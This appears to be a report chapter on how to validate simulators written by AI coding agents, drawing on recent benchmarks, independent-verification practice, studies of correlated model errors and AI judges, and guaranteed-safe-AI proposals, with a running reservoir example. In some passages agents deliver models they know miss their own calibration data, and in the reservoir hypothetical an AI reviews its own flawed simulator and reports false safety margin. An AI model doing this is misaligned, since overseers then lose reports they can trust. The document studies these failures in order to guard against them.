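A model can fit its data closely and still be physically impossible. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave coding agents descriptions and data for four simulated devices and a real switching magnet. Several agents produced models that fitted the data as closely as the measurement noise allowed, but one of these models created energy from nothing. The researchers caught this by checking the model against a physical law it had to obey. Most of the failed models deviated systematically from their own calibration data, and the agents delivered them anyway. The instructions had not stated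 how close the fit had to be. When the researchers stated a threshold, the agents compared their models with it and more of the models passed.

*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests OTF-Tools, which works mainly from records. OTF-Tools turns a document containing a process's rules and records into a program that reads the records and a simulator that applies the rules. It hides some of the recorded outcomes and accepts the simulator if its results match them closely enough. This is a history check, a test of whether a simulator reproduces recorded outcomes from recorded inputs.

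### Validation with and without measurements

An agent can also extend an existing simulator instead of writing a new one. In *Simthesizer* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the simulator predicts how fast a computer system can run language models for many users. The agent first turns a feature request into a detailed specification. If a choice that affects speed is still open, the agent is supposed to ask a person instead of picking a default. It then records which part of the simulator each decision belongs to before changing the code.

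When measurements of the real system exist, the agent runs the simulator on the same requests and compares total speed and internal quantities such as queue length. One new feature was speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts the next few tokens (pieces of words) and a large one checks them all in a single pass. For $K$ drafted tokens, the large model must process $K + 1$ positions. The agent's first version used $K + 1$ positions only in the last layer and $K$ in all the others. With three drafted tokens, the simulator would underestimate the work in those other layers by a quarter.

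The program ran without an error message but overestimated the system's throughput by 13.4%. Comparing its output with measurements led the agent to the misread rule, and the corrected version's total throughput was 4.7% too low. Kim and colleagues checked the correction on the same measurements that had revealed the mistake, so the 4.7% figure is partly a result of fitting to them.

The throughput error averaged 2.5% over three new features, compared with 6.0% when the same agent added them to two older simulators, whose parts are harder to change separately. Without the staged procedure, the error for speculative decoding was 4.7% instead of 2.8%, because the agent often started coding before it had the necessary details.

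Hardware that is not yet on sale cannot be measured, so the agent collects published results and existing software for similar systems and checks whether the simulator's behavior is consistent with them. Its report separates the decisions supported by this evidence from those that are only assumptions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish agreement with the real system. Comparing speeds alone would probably not have revealed the 13.4% error, because published speeds come from other machines and workloads. The error might still have been found by checking the code, rule by rule, against a description of speculative decoding.

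### Eighteen manufacturing tasks

The best count of silent errors comes from Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*. They built SimuLean, an open-source factory simulator that AI agents operate through commands such as "add a machine" or "connect these two". Its developers test the building blocks once, so an agent only has to arrange and configure them correctly. The benchmark has 18 tasks, which range from modelling a single machine to modelling production lines with published data. A typical task is one paragraph describing four machines in a row, the space between them and their average processing times.

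The researchers ran each model 100 times and compared it with a reference model they had written. A model passed only if the whole 90% confidence interval of the difference lay within ±5% for throughput and for the share of time that machines and workers are busy, and within ±15% for queue contents and waiting times. For example, a throughput 3% too high passes if the interval runs from 2% to 4%, but fails if it runs from 0% to 6%. Noise in the comparison therefore makes a model harder to accept. It would have made acceptance easier under the more common test, which checks whether a difference is statistically significant.

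The researchers fixed these limits before the main runs, and they ran the models themselves instead of relying on the agents' reports. They call a model that passes "valid", but in this report's terms the test is closer to verification, because it compares the model with another program rather than a factory.

Claude Opus 5.5 built valid models in 93 of 108 attempts (86%), taking a median of about two minutes each. It succeeded in every attempt at the single machines, the material-handling tasks and the published production lines. It succeeded in only 16 of 24 attempts at four tasks that the researchers had set aside while designing the commands.

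There were 243 attempts in total, counting the main experiment, the attempts by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and some variants of the set-up. Of these, 207 gave valid models, six ended when the agent reached a limit on the amount of text it could process, and the remaining 30 were silent errors.

| Silent error | Attempts | Flagged by the behavioural checks |
|---|---|---|
| Worker counted as busy during a break | 15 | 15 |
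| Demand doubled a second time | 9 | 0 |
| Wrong unit of time | 3 | 1 |
| Priority rule added that the task does not contain | 2 | 0 |
| Forklift's handling modelled differently from the task | 1 | 0 |

SimuLean's gate builds each model and runs it briefly to see whether it stops or gets stuck. It caught none of the 30. To find out why, the researchers planted 45 faults in correct models. The gate rejected only four, all of them missing connections that stopped a line. A model with a wrong capacity or processing time keeps running, so it passes the gate.

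They then wrote eight checks on a model's behaviour, for example that no parts vanish and that nobody works at a station that has stopped. The checks flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors and raised false alarms on 21 of the 207 valid models. The share of wrong models was 13% (30 of 237) before the checks and 7% (14 of 200) among the models the checks did not flag.

Even this modest improvement probably overstates how well such checks work. The researchers wrote them after seeing how the agents failed, and a single check, the one on stopped stations, caught all 15 worker errors. The sixteenth flag was accidental, because the check went off for a reason unrelated to the wrong unit. The eight checks caught 11 of the 45 planted faults, compared with 32 for the reference models. Someone writing checks for a new kind of simulator, without knowing its typical mistakes, would probably get results closer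 to 11 of 45 than 16 of 30.

How much a silent error matters depends on the question the model is used to answer. In the models with the worker error, the worker appeared busy 94% of the time instead of 88%, while throughput and queues were correct. The error would not affect a manager planning output, but a manager who wanted to give the worker another task would see only half the worker's actual spare time.

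### Why a misread description passes every internal check

The nine attempts that doubled the demand all came from one task. The agent was told that demand "has doubled" and was given a starting model that already contained the doubled demand. Every attempt at the task doubled it again. The researchers classify the task's text as ambiguous, and a hurried engineer might make the same mistake. The resulting model correctly simulated a factory with four times the original demand. Parts did not vanish, queues grew as they should and workers took their breaks, so checking the model alone would not have revealed the error.

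The errors in the unit of time show this with a formula. One of the eight checks uses Little's law, which holds for any steady process:

$$L = \lambda W.$$

Here $L$ is the average number of parts in the system, $\lambda$ the number that arrive per hour and $W$ the average number of hours each one stays. If a part arrives every 3 minutes and stays for 30, then $L = 20 \times 0.5 = 10$. If the agent reads the minutes as hours, a part arrives every 3 hours and stays for 30, and $L = \tfrac{1}{3} \times 30 = 10$. The law holds in both models, although the second produces a sixtieth as many parts per hour. This mistake occurred in two attempts at a task about dividing storage space between machines. The best division was still found both times, because the error was common to all the options and left their order intact, but every predicted output was useless.

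The same could happen at the reservoir. Suppose the description mentions a new basin upstream that holds back a quarter of the storm water, and the forecast inflow of 40 million cubic metres already allows for it. An AI that subtracts the quarter again simulates an inflow of 30 million. With a release of 20 million, it predicts a peak of 98 m, but the lake will reach 99 m. The simulated water still balances, and releasing an extra million still lowers the peak by exactly 0.1 m. Someone can notice the mistake only by comparing the simulated inflow with the forecast, or the simulator with one that somebody else built from the same description.

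A more exact description prevents some of these errors. Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote models for six of the tasks from scratch with SimPy, a Python library for discrete-event simulation, and all 18 attempts were valid. In SimuLean, 15 of 18 attempts at these tasks were valid, and the other three had the worker error. But the SimPy instructions defined each quantity the program had to report, and counted a worker as busy only when "working on a part". That wording makes the worker error very unlikely, so the comparison doesn't show that writing code from scratch is more reliable. The SimPy programs were about 100 lines long and took a median of 32 seconds to write, compared with 109 seconds for the SimuLean models.

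The agents never asked a question in any of the 243 attempts. They made assumptions and stated them in their reports. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira suggest having the agent list the ambiguities in a request before it starts building, though they did not test this.

### A loan program that reproduced history

Comparing a simulator's output with records can reveal a misread rule, but only if the rule made a difference in those records. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues give the example of a loan office where every applicant in the records took exactly one day to complete a form. An AI-written simulator read each applicant's time from the records, then ignored it and used one day for everyone. It reproduced every recorded outcome in four separate periods, and OTF-Tools accepted it with a perfect score.

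When the program was run with one applicant finishing the form in a second, it predicted a time that was a full day too late. The error also affected other applicants who were waiting for the same staff. The records cannot reveal this error because every applicant in them took exactly a day to finish the form, so a program that uses the time and one that ignores it give identical results. The problem is this lack of variation, not confounding, and a longer history would not help unless somebody in it took more or less than a day.

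The researchers therefore built Vouch, a program that decides separately for each question whether to release a simulator's answer. Take the question of when a certain case would finish if one technician were away from 8:00 to 12:00. Vouch goes through these steps:

1. A language model turns the question into a structured change, with the period, the group of workers, the hours and the result to report. Ordinary code checks that these exist in the document and fit its rules. It can't detect a misreading that makes sense, such as the right workers with the wrong hours.
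2. The simulator has to reproduce the recorded history of that period exactly.
3. Vouch runs tests aimed at the requested kind of change. In this example, the absent technician may not start any task between 8:00 and 12:00, and nothing before 8:00 may change.
4. It stores the results. If a program fails a test, Vouch refuses later questions about the same kind of change to the same part of the process.

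The third step uses metamorphic tests. For the loan office, Vouch adds an hour to another applicant's form and checks whether the output changes. The program that ignores the times fails because its output stays the same. Vouch releases an answer only if at least one test that exercised the changed input passed and none failed, and it does not check the answer itself.

### What the targeted tests caught

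To measure the effect, the researchers needed questions with exact answers, so they fixed every random event in advance and printed it in the document. For example, if 50% of cases take route A at some decision, each case has a number between 0 and 1 and takes route A when that number is below 0.5. Changing the share to 30% then sends a case with the number 0.4 down the other route, and anyone with the document can work out the consequences. Separately written reference programs supplied the correct answers.

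One question was when a certain case would end if such a decision in the loan process were changed to a split of 30% and 70%. The correct answer was 207,014 seconds, or 2.4 days. All six loan simulators that Claude models had built with OTF-Tools passed the history check, but each returned the recorded value, 47,253 seconds, or about 13 hours. They ignored the stated shares, which never vary in the records. Vouch found the fault through another case, which had to switch routes under the new shares but did not in any of the six simulators.

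Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 built 62 simulators in total, using OTF-Tools, DEVS-Gen and a general coding agent. The simulators covered loan applications, a pharmacy, a factory and a computer cluster. They returned answers to 6,352 of 7,056 questions, counting a question once for each simulator that received it.

| Check before release | Answers released | Wrong | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
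| The builder's own check | 6,352 | 277 | 0 |
| History check | about 6,005 | 207 | 277 |
| Vouch | about 5,650 | 5 | 430 |

Vouch released answers to 80.1% of the questions, and fewer than one in a thousand of those answers was wrong. Compared with the history check alone, it withheld 202 more wrong answers and 153 more correct ones. That trade-off is good if a wrong answer could lead someone to approve a harmful action, but poor for a planner who only wants rough ideas.

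The improvement over the history check alone depended almost entirely on the choice of tests. When the researchers replaced the targeted tests with general ones that changed randomly chosen kinds of input, 205 wrong answers remained, almost as many as with the history check alone. Of the 277 wrong answers, 195 came from questions about the shares at a decision, and the general tests included none for that kind of change. Vouch's list of tests was therefore as important as the idea of testing each question. The researchers wrote the list by hand and developed it on separate questions, but those questions covered the same kinds of change, so a fault involving another kind could still go undetected.

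The benefit also depended on how the simulator was built. The 202 additional wrong answers all came from programs built with OTF-Tools. For DEVS-Gen, five wrong answers passed the history check and five passed Vouch. The 16 simulators written by the general coding agent gave no wrong answers, so Vouch had none to withhold, and it withheld about a dozen correct ones. About 70% of the answers from simulators written by smaller models with freely available weights were wrong, and Vouch released answers to only 4% of the questions put to those simulators.

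Vouch withheld some correct answers because it keeps a record of failed tests. Once a program had failed a test about removing a particular machine, Vouch refused every later question about that machine, including those the program would have answered correctly. Repeating the tests for each question would have released 71 more correct answers and no more wrong ones, but would have needed 1.92 extra runs per question instead of 1.54. For a simulator that runs in seconds, repeating the tests seems clearly better.

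Vouch released no answers after a change in the rules. The researchers added one worker to a group, stated this in the document and used the existing programs to answer questions about periods under the new rule. Of the programs' answers, 47% were wrong. Every program failed the history check on every such period, so Vouch withheld all the answers, including the 53% that were correct. Accepting an answer only when a language model reading the document reached the same one kept answers to 47% of the questions, none of them wrong. When the researchers reworded the rules without changing their meaning, Vouch repeated its tests and released answers to 72% of the questions, again with no errors. Withholding every answer after a rule change is safer than releasing wrong ones, but an operator whose dam has gained a new gate would have to get the simulator rewritten before Vouch could approve anything.

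### From small processes to real systems

In most of these experiments, the researchers had the complete rules of the system in writing. The descriptions for DEVS-Gen are 500 to 1,000 words long, and a period in the loan office contains 15 cases. Even SimuLean's one plant-sized test, a welding workshop, came with a detailed 2,400-word specification. An 86% success rate on such tasks is evidence that a current AI can turn clear rules into a correct program, but not that it can work out the rules of a system that nobody has fully described.

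Vouch's most productive test also relies on information that real organisations lack, such as the random number that sent a loan application to a second reviewer. Without it, a tester can still change the share of cases sent down each route and check over many runs that about 30% take the first route. This check would have exposed the six loan simulators, because they did not respond to the new shares, but it could not confirm when a particular case would finish.

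The reference answers could also be wrong. Claude models helped write the reference program for the loan office and the pharmacy, and another Claude model wrote the program that checked it. If they all misread a rule in the same way as the simulators, the scores would not show the error. Independent agents working only from the text reached the same results on a sample, so such an error is less likely, but the researchers do not rule it out.

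For the reservoir, these results apply best to the parts that follow known rules, such as the water balance and the written order for opening the gates. An AI could probably code these correctly within minutes. The owner could test them in Vouch's way, by shifting the time of a gate opening in a past storm by an hour and checking that the lake level changes afterwards but not before. No document contains the rule for how much rain runs off the hills, so code that follows the description perfectly can still predict the wrong peak. The owner needs to check that prediction against measurements from real storms.

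## Who checks a simulator that an AI built

The forecast inflow of 40 million cubic metres already allows for the upstream basin from the last example. Suppose one AI handles the whole decision and subtracts the basin's quarter a second time. It expects 30 million and proposes releasing only 5 million to save water. The simulator it wrote repeats the mistake and gives a peak of 99.5 m. When asked to review the result, the AI reports half a metre of margin and says the simulator correctly allows for the basin. The lake actually rises to 100.5 m, and water goes over the dam.

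The proposal, the simulation and the review all depend on one reading of one sentence, so they are not three independent reasons to approve the release. If each step had an independent 10% chance of misreading the sentence in the same way, all three would do so in one of every 1,000 decisions, but if they shared a single reading with that 10% chance, all three would be wrong in one of every ten. A second AI reduces the risk only as far as it tends to read such sentences differently from the first.

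### Independence in engineering

Software engineers call a check by outsiders independent verification and validation, or IV&V. IEEE 1012, a standard for this work from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, distinguishes three kinds of independence, which NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* explains. Technical independence means that the checkers use their own expertise to assess the product, separately from the developer. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the check and decides what to test, how and when. Financial independence means that someone outside the developing organisation controls the budget for the check.

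For the reservoir, a technically independent checker would work from the forecast and the dam's documents instead of the AI's summary of them. Managerial independence would prevent the AI and the team that runs it from choosing which past storms to use in the tests. Financial independence would prevent the people who want the release approved from controlling the checkers' budget.

NASA's *SWE-141* requires independent software checks for the agency's highest category of project and for some others. NASA also reports that problems appeared well into the operation of the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, although its best engineers had worked on the software. That is a good reason to have outsiders check software, but we can't tell from it how many of those problems they would have caught earlier.

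A 1993 National Academies review of the Shuttle's software describes how deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to reduce independent checking. Checking should instead increase when the changes are large, the deadline is critical and an undiscovered error would have serious consequences. Managers could face the same pressure every day if an AI can rewrite their simulator in ten minutes.

All three kinds of independence keep the developer from controlling the check, but they don't ensure that the checkers make different mistakes. A reviewing AI from another company, funded separately, has probably still learned from much of the same text as the AI that built the simulator, so it could make some of the same mistakes.

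### Whether separate versions fail separately

In a classic experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Without contact with one another, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran all the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

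Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a screening test of 200 cases. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

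A majority vote among three programs still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a trio on 131. About 68% of the possible trios never failed, but the others failed on about 415 inputs each, so for those the vote was no better than a typical single program. If failures had been independent, an average trio would have failed on less than one input in the million, as the expected count of 115 implies.

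In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one language model, this share of the gain fell below 30%. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or rewording the request.

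Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers from hundreds of models. On one set of tests, every question had three wrong answers, so two wrong models choosing at random would pick the same one a third of the time. They actually did so about 60% of the time. Models from the same developer chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, so better models are not necessarily better checks on one another.

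In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so when the vote was wrong, some model had the right answer in about nine cases out of ten. A checker who looked into every disagreement could use those minority answers, which a vote discards, but would also have to look into many disagreements where the majority was right.

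A high correlation between models' errors can overstate how much they share the same misunderstandings. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three older language models in forecasting events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier work. But two forecasters who always say "50%" have perfectly correlated errors even if they share no misunderstanding, because their errors depend only on what happens. Part of the 0.77 probably comes from events that nobody could predict.

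*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap. Three leading models checked whether pieces of work met written requirements, and their errors overlapped by only 16% for research reports and 21% for code. Some models were too strict and others too lenient. The low overlap is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the errors were independent. If two judges each made independent errors on 20% of the items, they would both be wrong on only 11% of the items that either got wrong.

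On this evidence, a model from a different developer is useful as a second checker, more so than a second copy of the same model. Neither removes errors caused by an ambiguous description. In the factory task where demand "has doubled", all nine attempts doubled it again, so comparing them would have shown complete agreement on the wrong demand.

### Human experts

A hydrologist could have settled the question about the basin with one phone call to the forecasters. People who know a system also notice what its description leaves out, such as a bank that may slip when the lake's water level drops quickly. And the dam's owner can hold them responsible for what they approve.

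The obvious problem is the time human reviewers need. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had AI agents model a whole welding workshop. They estimate, from experience rather than measurement, that a simulation engineer would need about two weeks to build and debug such a model. An agent writing Python built and checked one in about eight minutes. The programs were roughly 1,000 lines long. If a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, reading one takes about five hours, and the reviewer gets through only about 27 lines in the time the agent needs to produce a new version.

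Reviewing also takes skill, which modellers have so far acquired by building models. If AI does the building, fewer people will learn to recognise a bad model. There is some evidence of a similar loss in medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish endoscopy centres. After the centres introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop, and detecting growths is a different skill from building models. But the Crater analysis for *Columbia* illustrates the risk of inexperience in engineering, since the engineer who ran the tool had used it only twice before.

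Experts should therefore spend their time where an AI's mistakes are hardest to find by other means. In the factory benchmark, checks on the model alone could not reveal a misread description, so a person should check the description before the code. The expert should also work out a rough answer before seeing the AI's. For the reservoir, the bare water balance takes a minute to calculate and gives 100.5 m. An expert who has that number will ask why the simulator gives 99.5 m, but one who reads the AI's explanation first may simply find it convincing.

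People share misunderstandings too, as Knight and Leveson found. Two engineers from the same office who have always read "inflow" the same way are not much more independent than two copies of a model.

### Other AIs as judges

An AI judge is cheap to run and can read every line of every version. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that even two reviews by the same model shared only about half of their findings, so a second review can turn up new faults. It is harder to tell whether a judge's approval is evidence that the simulator is valid.

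Abdul-Muumin and colleagues compared AI judges with Vouch, their program that tests how a simulator responds to a change before releasing the simulator's answer. Claude models built the simulators, and 4.4% of the simulators' answers were wrong. In the table, each judge accepts the same number of answers as Vouch, chosen as the ones the judge was most confident about.

| Judge built on Claude Haiku 5.5 | Answers judged | Wrong among those the judge accepted | Wrong among those Vouch accepted |
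|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the program, the question and the answer | 2,028 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Reads the program, without question or answer | 6,352 | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Can also run the program | 679 | 1.4% | 0.0% |

The judge that saw only the program did little better than accepting answers at random. Letting the judge run the program helped less than expected, because it did so in only 42% of cases and decided the rest by reading. A judge built on the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the program in 11 of 50 cases.

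Sonnet's judges accepted no wrong answers, but this is very weak evidence that they are reliable, because the researchers tested them on so few wrong answers. The larger of the two samples had 101 answers, at most four of them wrong. A judge that catches only half of all wrong answers would catch all four about one time in 16.

### Judging whether a flaw matters

Nearly every simulator has faults, so a judge has to find them and then decide whether they make the simulator's advice wrong. In SIRIS, the test by Hwang and colleagues described earlier, a flawed simulator gave good advice on one problem in each pair and bad advice on the other. GPT-6 Astra did best, and only it and GPT-6.1 Sol solved both problems in a pair in more than half of their attempts.

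Many of the weaker models followed the simulator even when it was wrong. Grok 4.5 chose correctly in all 87 attempts where the simulator's advice was sound, but in only 2 of the 87 where it was unsound. With the unaltered simulator, nearly every model chose correctly almost every time. A model's good results with a sound simulator therefore don't show that it will notice an unsound one.

Telling the models to inspect the code had mixed effects. With that instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the flaw in 166 of 174 responses, up from 112, and correctly rejected bad advice 59 times, up from 34. But it also rejected good advice more often, and its correct decisions to keep a recommendation fell from 76 to 60. Its total of correct decisions therefore rose only slightly, from 110 to 119. A second round of review corrected 17 choices by GPT-5.6 Terra but made 15 correct ones wrong.

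The simulator's output can also mislead a judge. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw the simulator's code, costs and settings, its average accuracy over the two kinds of problem was 89%. When it also saw the predictions, its accuracy dropped to 79%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the drop was from 59% to 55%. Accuracy rose again for both models when they were also given the execution records, so the effect depends on what else the judge sees, and the researchers tested only these two models. Still, it is easy to ask a judge for its opinion of the code before showing it the predictions.

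These experiments have two limitations that matter to anyone relying on GPT-6 Astra's high score. First, each problem had a single planted flaw that a careful reader could find by comparing the code with a written specification. A river simulator may have many flaws, including some that don't contradict any document. Second, the correct answers came from the unaltered simulator, so an AI that shared that simulator's assumptions about the hardware would lose no points for them, even if they were wrong.

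### Credibility scores

Some researchers want to automate the whole assessment. Shrikant, Andelfinger and Cai (2026) present such a system, AutoCred, in *LLM-Assisted Credibility Scoring for Simulation Models from Raw Time-Series*. A language model reads the description of a simulator and lists the behaviour it should show, with a weight for each item. It then writes code to plot the simulator's output, describes the plots and gives each item a score between 0 and 1. A further step looks for contradictions among the weights, scores and description. The credibility of a run is

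$$A = \sum_k w_k\, s_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$ and $s_k$ its score, and the final figure is the average over all runs.

AutoCred separates working models from badly broken ones. A simulation of wolves and sheep scored 94% to 95% when both species survived, and 9% to 11% with settings that made the wolves die out. The scores were also stable across repeated assessments.

But AutoCred compares a simulator with its description, and the description can be wrong. The researchers tested it on a share-price model that treats gains and losses alike, although the model was required to show larger swings after losses, which it cannot do. When the description said which model had produced the data, the score was still 91% to 93%. Shrikant and colleagues consider that score correct because the output agrees with the stated model. But it would badly mislead someone who needs the missing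 effect to judge a trade. The reservoir simulator that subtracts the basin twice would probably score well too, if its description said to subtract it.

Averaging scores can also hide a serious failure. For a simulation of flocking birds, AutoCred gave the items weights of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 and scores of 0.96, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.95, for a weighted total of 94.7%. If the third item, which covers collisions, had scored zero, the total would still have been 76%. A dam simulator that doesn't conserve water should fail outright, however realistic its storms look. Shrikant and colleagues acknowledge that AutoCred cannot replace human expertise.

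Two further studies point to the same limit. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that an AI judge misses defects when the evidence for them lies in a part of the world it cannot see. The judge can also introduce new defects if another system automatically acts on its reports. The paper advises checking every repair with an instrument outside the loop of judge and builder. *VerifierBench* (2026) studied AI agents that write programs to check other agents' work. Some agents tested their checking program only on solutions that its own rules already allowed. As in the basin example, the program passes such a test because both are based on the same misreading. The researchers selected failures in order to explain them, so the study doesn't show how common this is.

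An AI judge is therefore most useful for listing suspected faults that somebody can then confirm by running tests. Its approval is much weaker evidence, particularly if the judge is the model that built the simulator.

### Building the simulator twice

The owner can have a second AI build another simulator from the same documents and compare the two, rather than asking it for an opinion. The comparison measures how much the simulators disagree, and somebody then has to explain the difference. The welding workshop is the best example.

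The workshop makes steel joints for the foundations of offshore wind turbines. A published study had modelled it with FlexSim, a commercial simulator. The AI agents worked from a specification of about 2,400 words, which covered eight stages of work, 13 operators, four overhead cranes and five loops for repairing defects. In the published model, each foundation took 4.84 working days. Three agents each wrote their own Python program and got between 5.11 and 5.14 days.

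Three separate programs gave times about 6% longer than the published model's. A single slow result would have looked like an agent's mistake, but because all three agreed, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira checked the published model stage by stage. They found that it kept the wrong crane busy during one assembly step. With the crane corrected, the model gave 4.98 days per foundation. The workshop was meant to finish one foundation per five-day week, so the margin fell from 0.16 days to 0.02, and the corrected model met the target in only about half of its runs.

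The researchers then gave a corrected specification to nine new agents, and all nine of the resulting models came within 0.4% of the corrected original. This result slightly overstates the agents' performance because, besides fixing the crane, the researchers had changed two other rules in the specification to match how the original model ran.

Six agents had also used the first specification to build the workshop in SimuLean, the simulator designed for AI agents. Their results ranged from 4.86 to 5.12 days, and those closest to the published figure came from agents that had simplified some of the rules. Anyone who judged the models by their agreement with the published one would have preferred the simplified models, and the error would have remained.

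This is good evidence that comparing models finds mistakes that experts have missed, and at about two dollars per Python model, it is cheap enough for almost any important decision. But the study modelled only one workshop, and nobody compared the results with a real one. All the agents were Claude models, and one of the original model's authors wrote the specification, so any rule he had misunderstood would have been wrong in every version.

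Such a comparison is more informative if the owner varies what the versions have in common. One agent could work from the original documents and another from a summary, and the two could use language models from different developers. A person could also build a third, much cruder version. If the results agree, the remaining risk is mostly in what all the versions took from the same source, which for the reservoir includes the forecast.

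### Letting the real system decide

A measurement does not depend on how anyone interpreted the description. If the simulator predicts that the lake will fall by 50 cm and it falls by 30 cm, the AI cannot dispute the 20 cm difference, provided that someone other than the AI recorded the prediction and reads the gauge. Much of the work of validation is making sure that this happens.

The owner can withhold some data from the AI by giving the records of several storms to a custodian before the AI starts work. The custodian then runs the finished simulator on them once. Researchers who predict protein structures have worked this way since 1994 in a contest called CASP. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, and teams submit predictions without seeing them. The success of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold in the 2020 round convinced biologists partly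 because the program could not have been fitted to the answers.

Sealed data become a weaker test each time they are reused. If a worthless simulator has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the AI may revise it and try again, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes ($1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$). The custodian should therefore limit the number of attempts and report only whether the simulator passed, because the AI could use detailed scores to adjust it. Public records are hard to seal because a language model may have learned about an event such as a famous flood during training, even if nobody gave it the file.

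The other method is to register a prediction before a trial or a storm, as Google's teams did when they submitted flu forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. The owner writes a file that records the exact version of the simulator, the predicted value, the tolerance and what will happen if the prediction misses. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the file keeps the prediction secret but lets others detect any later change. Registration matters more when an AI writes the simulator, because within minutes the AI can produce a plausible explanation for any miss and a new version that fits the result.

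Comparing the simulator with the real system is the most independent of these checks, but also the narrowest. A withheld storm record tests the simulator only on what the operators did during that storm, and a safe trial tests it only on a small release. If an overflow has never happened, there is no record of it to test against. For such cases, the owner has to rely on people, other models, and whatever parts of the system the engineers can measure separately.

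### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David "davidad" Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious approach that aims to remove the need to trust the AI that makes the plan. A world model describes mathematically how actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the plan meets the specification according to the world model. An AI may help write the world model, but in the versions most relevant here, human experts audit it.

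For the reservoir, the world model might be the water balance together with the claim that the inflow $I$ will not exceed 55 million cubic metres. The specification is that the lake stays at or below 100 m. With a release of $r$ million, the verifier has to show that

$$97 - \frac{r}{10} + \frac{I}{10} \le 100 \quad \text{for every } I \le 55,$$

which holds whenever $r$ is at least 25. Unlike a simulation, this covers every inflow up to the limit at once. A short, well-tested program can check the proof, and it does not matter how clever or how dishonest the AI was that proposed the release.

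If the world model is wrong, a plan can have a valid proof and still be dangerous. Suppose the AI that helped write the model subtracted the basin again. The limit on the inflow becomes 41.25 million, and the verifier certifies a release of 11.25 million. With an inflow of 55 million, the lake would reach about 101.4 m. An AI that searches for the cheapest certified plan will also tend to choose plans for which the world model is too optimistic.

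Critics think this problem defeats the proposal for the dangers that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof applies to symbols, not to the physical world. He thinks it can at best give guarantees about rough approximations of real behaviour over short periods, because nobody can model a human body or a society in enough detail, or measure its starting state. Oreskes and colleagues made much the same argument about groundwater models thirty years earlier.

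However, Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to give ranges instead of exact values, as the limit of 55 million does, as long as reality stays inside them. The operator can also compare the model with new measurements during the action and switch to a simple fallback when the two no longer agree. This answers Dickson fairly well for a dam gate or a power grid, where engineers can measure the ranges and have a safe state to return to. It does not help much with the release of a new organism, because nobody knows how wide the ranges should be and stopping may be impossible.

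The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million to develop the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. ARIA originally planned to build tools for writing world models and specifications, fund a new organisation that would train AI to use them, and try the result in areas such as energy networks. In late 2025 it dropped its plan to fund the new organisation, because general-purpose AI had advanced so quickly, and concentrated on the mathematical tools.

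Better tools should make proofs easier to produce, but someone will still have to audit the world model. The proof assumes the limit of 55 million, so it can't help an expert decide whether to approve that number. The evidence for it has to come from rain gauges, past floods and other people's models of the same hills.

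## How much validation a decision requires

Whoever audits the 55 million cubic metre limit has to decide when the evidence for it is good enough. Engineers and medical regulators mostly ask for more evidence when a decision relies more on the simulator and when a wrong decision would do more harm.

The part about harm follows from weighing costs. Suppose an action brings a benefit $B$ if the simulator's approval is right and does harm $H$ if it is wrong, and let $p$ be the probability that it is wrong. On average, the action is worthwhile if $(1-p)B$ exceeds $pH$, which means

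$$p < \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

Suppose releasing 15 million cubic metres before the storm instead of 20 million saves water worth €1 million, and an overflow would do €500 million of damage. The smaller release makes sense only if the chance that it leads to an overflow is below 1/501, or about 0.2%. Past results could hardly show this. If a simulator has approved $n$ comparable releases and none led to an overflow, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$, so the owner would need about 1,500 storms without an overflow. If an overflow cost only €1 million, the smaller release would make sense at any chance below 50%, and five storms without an overflow would be enough.

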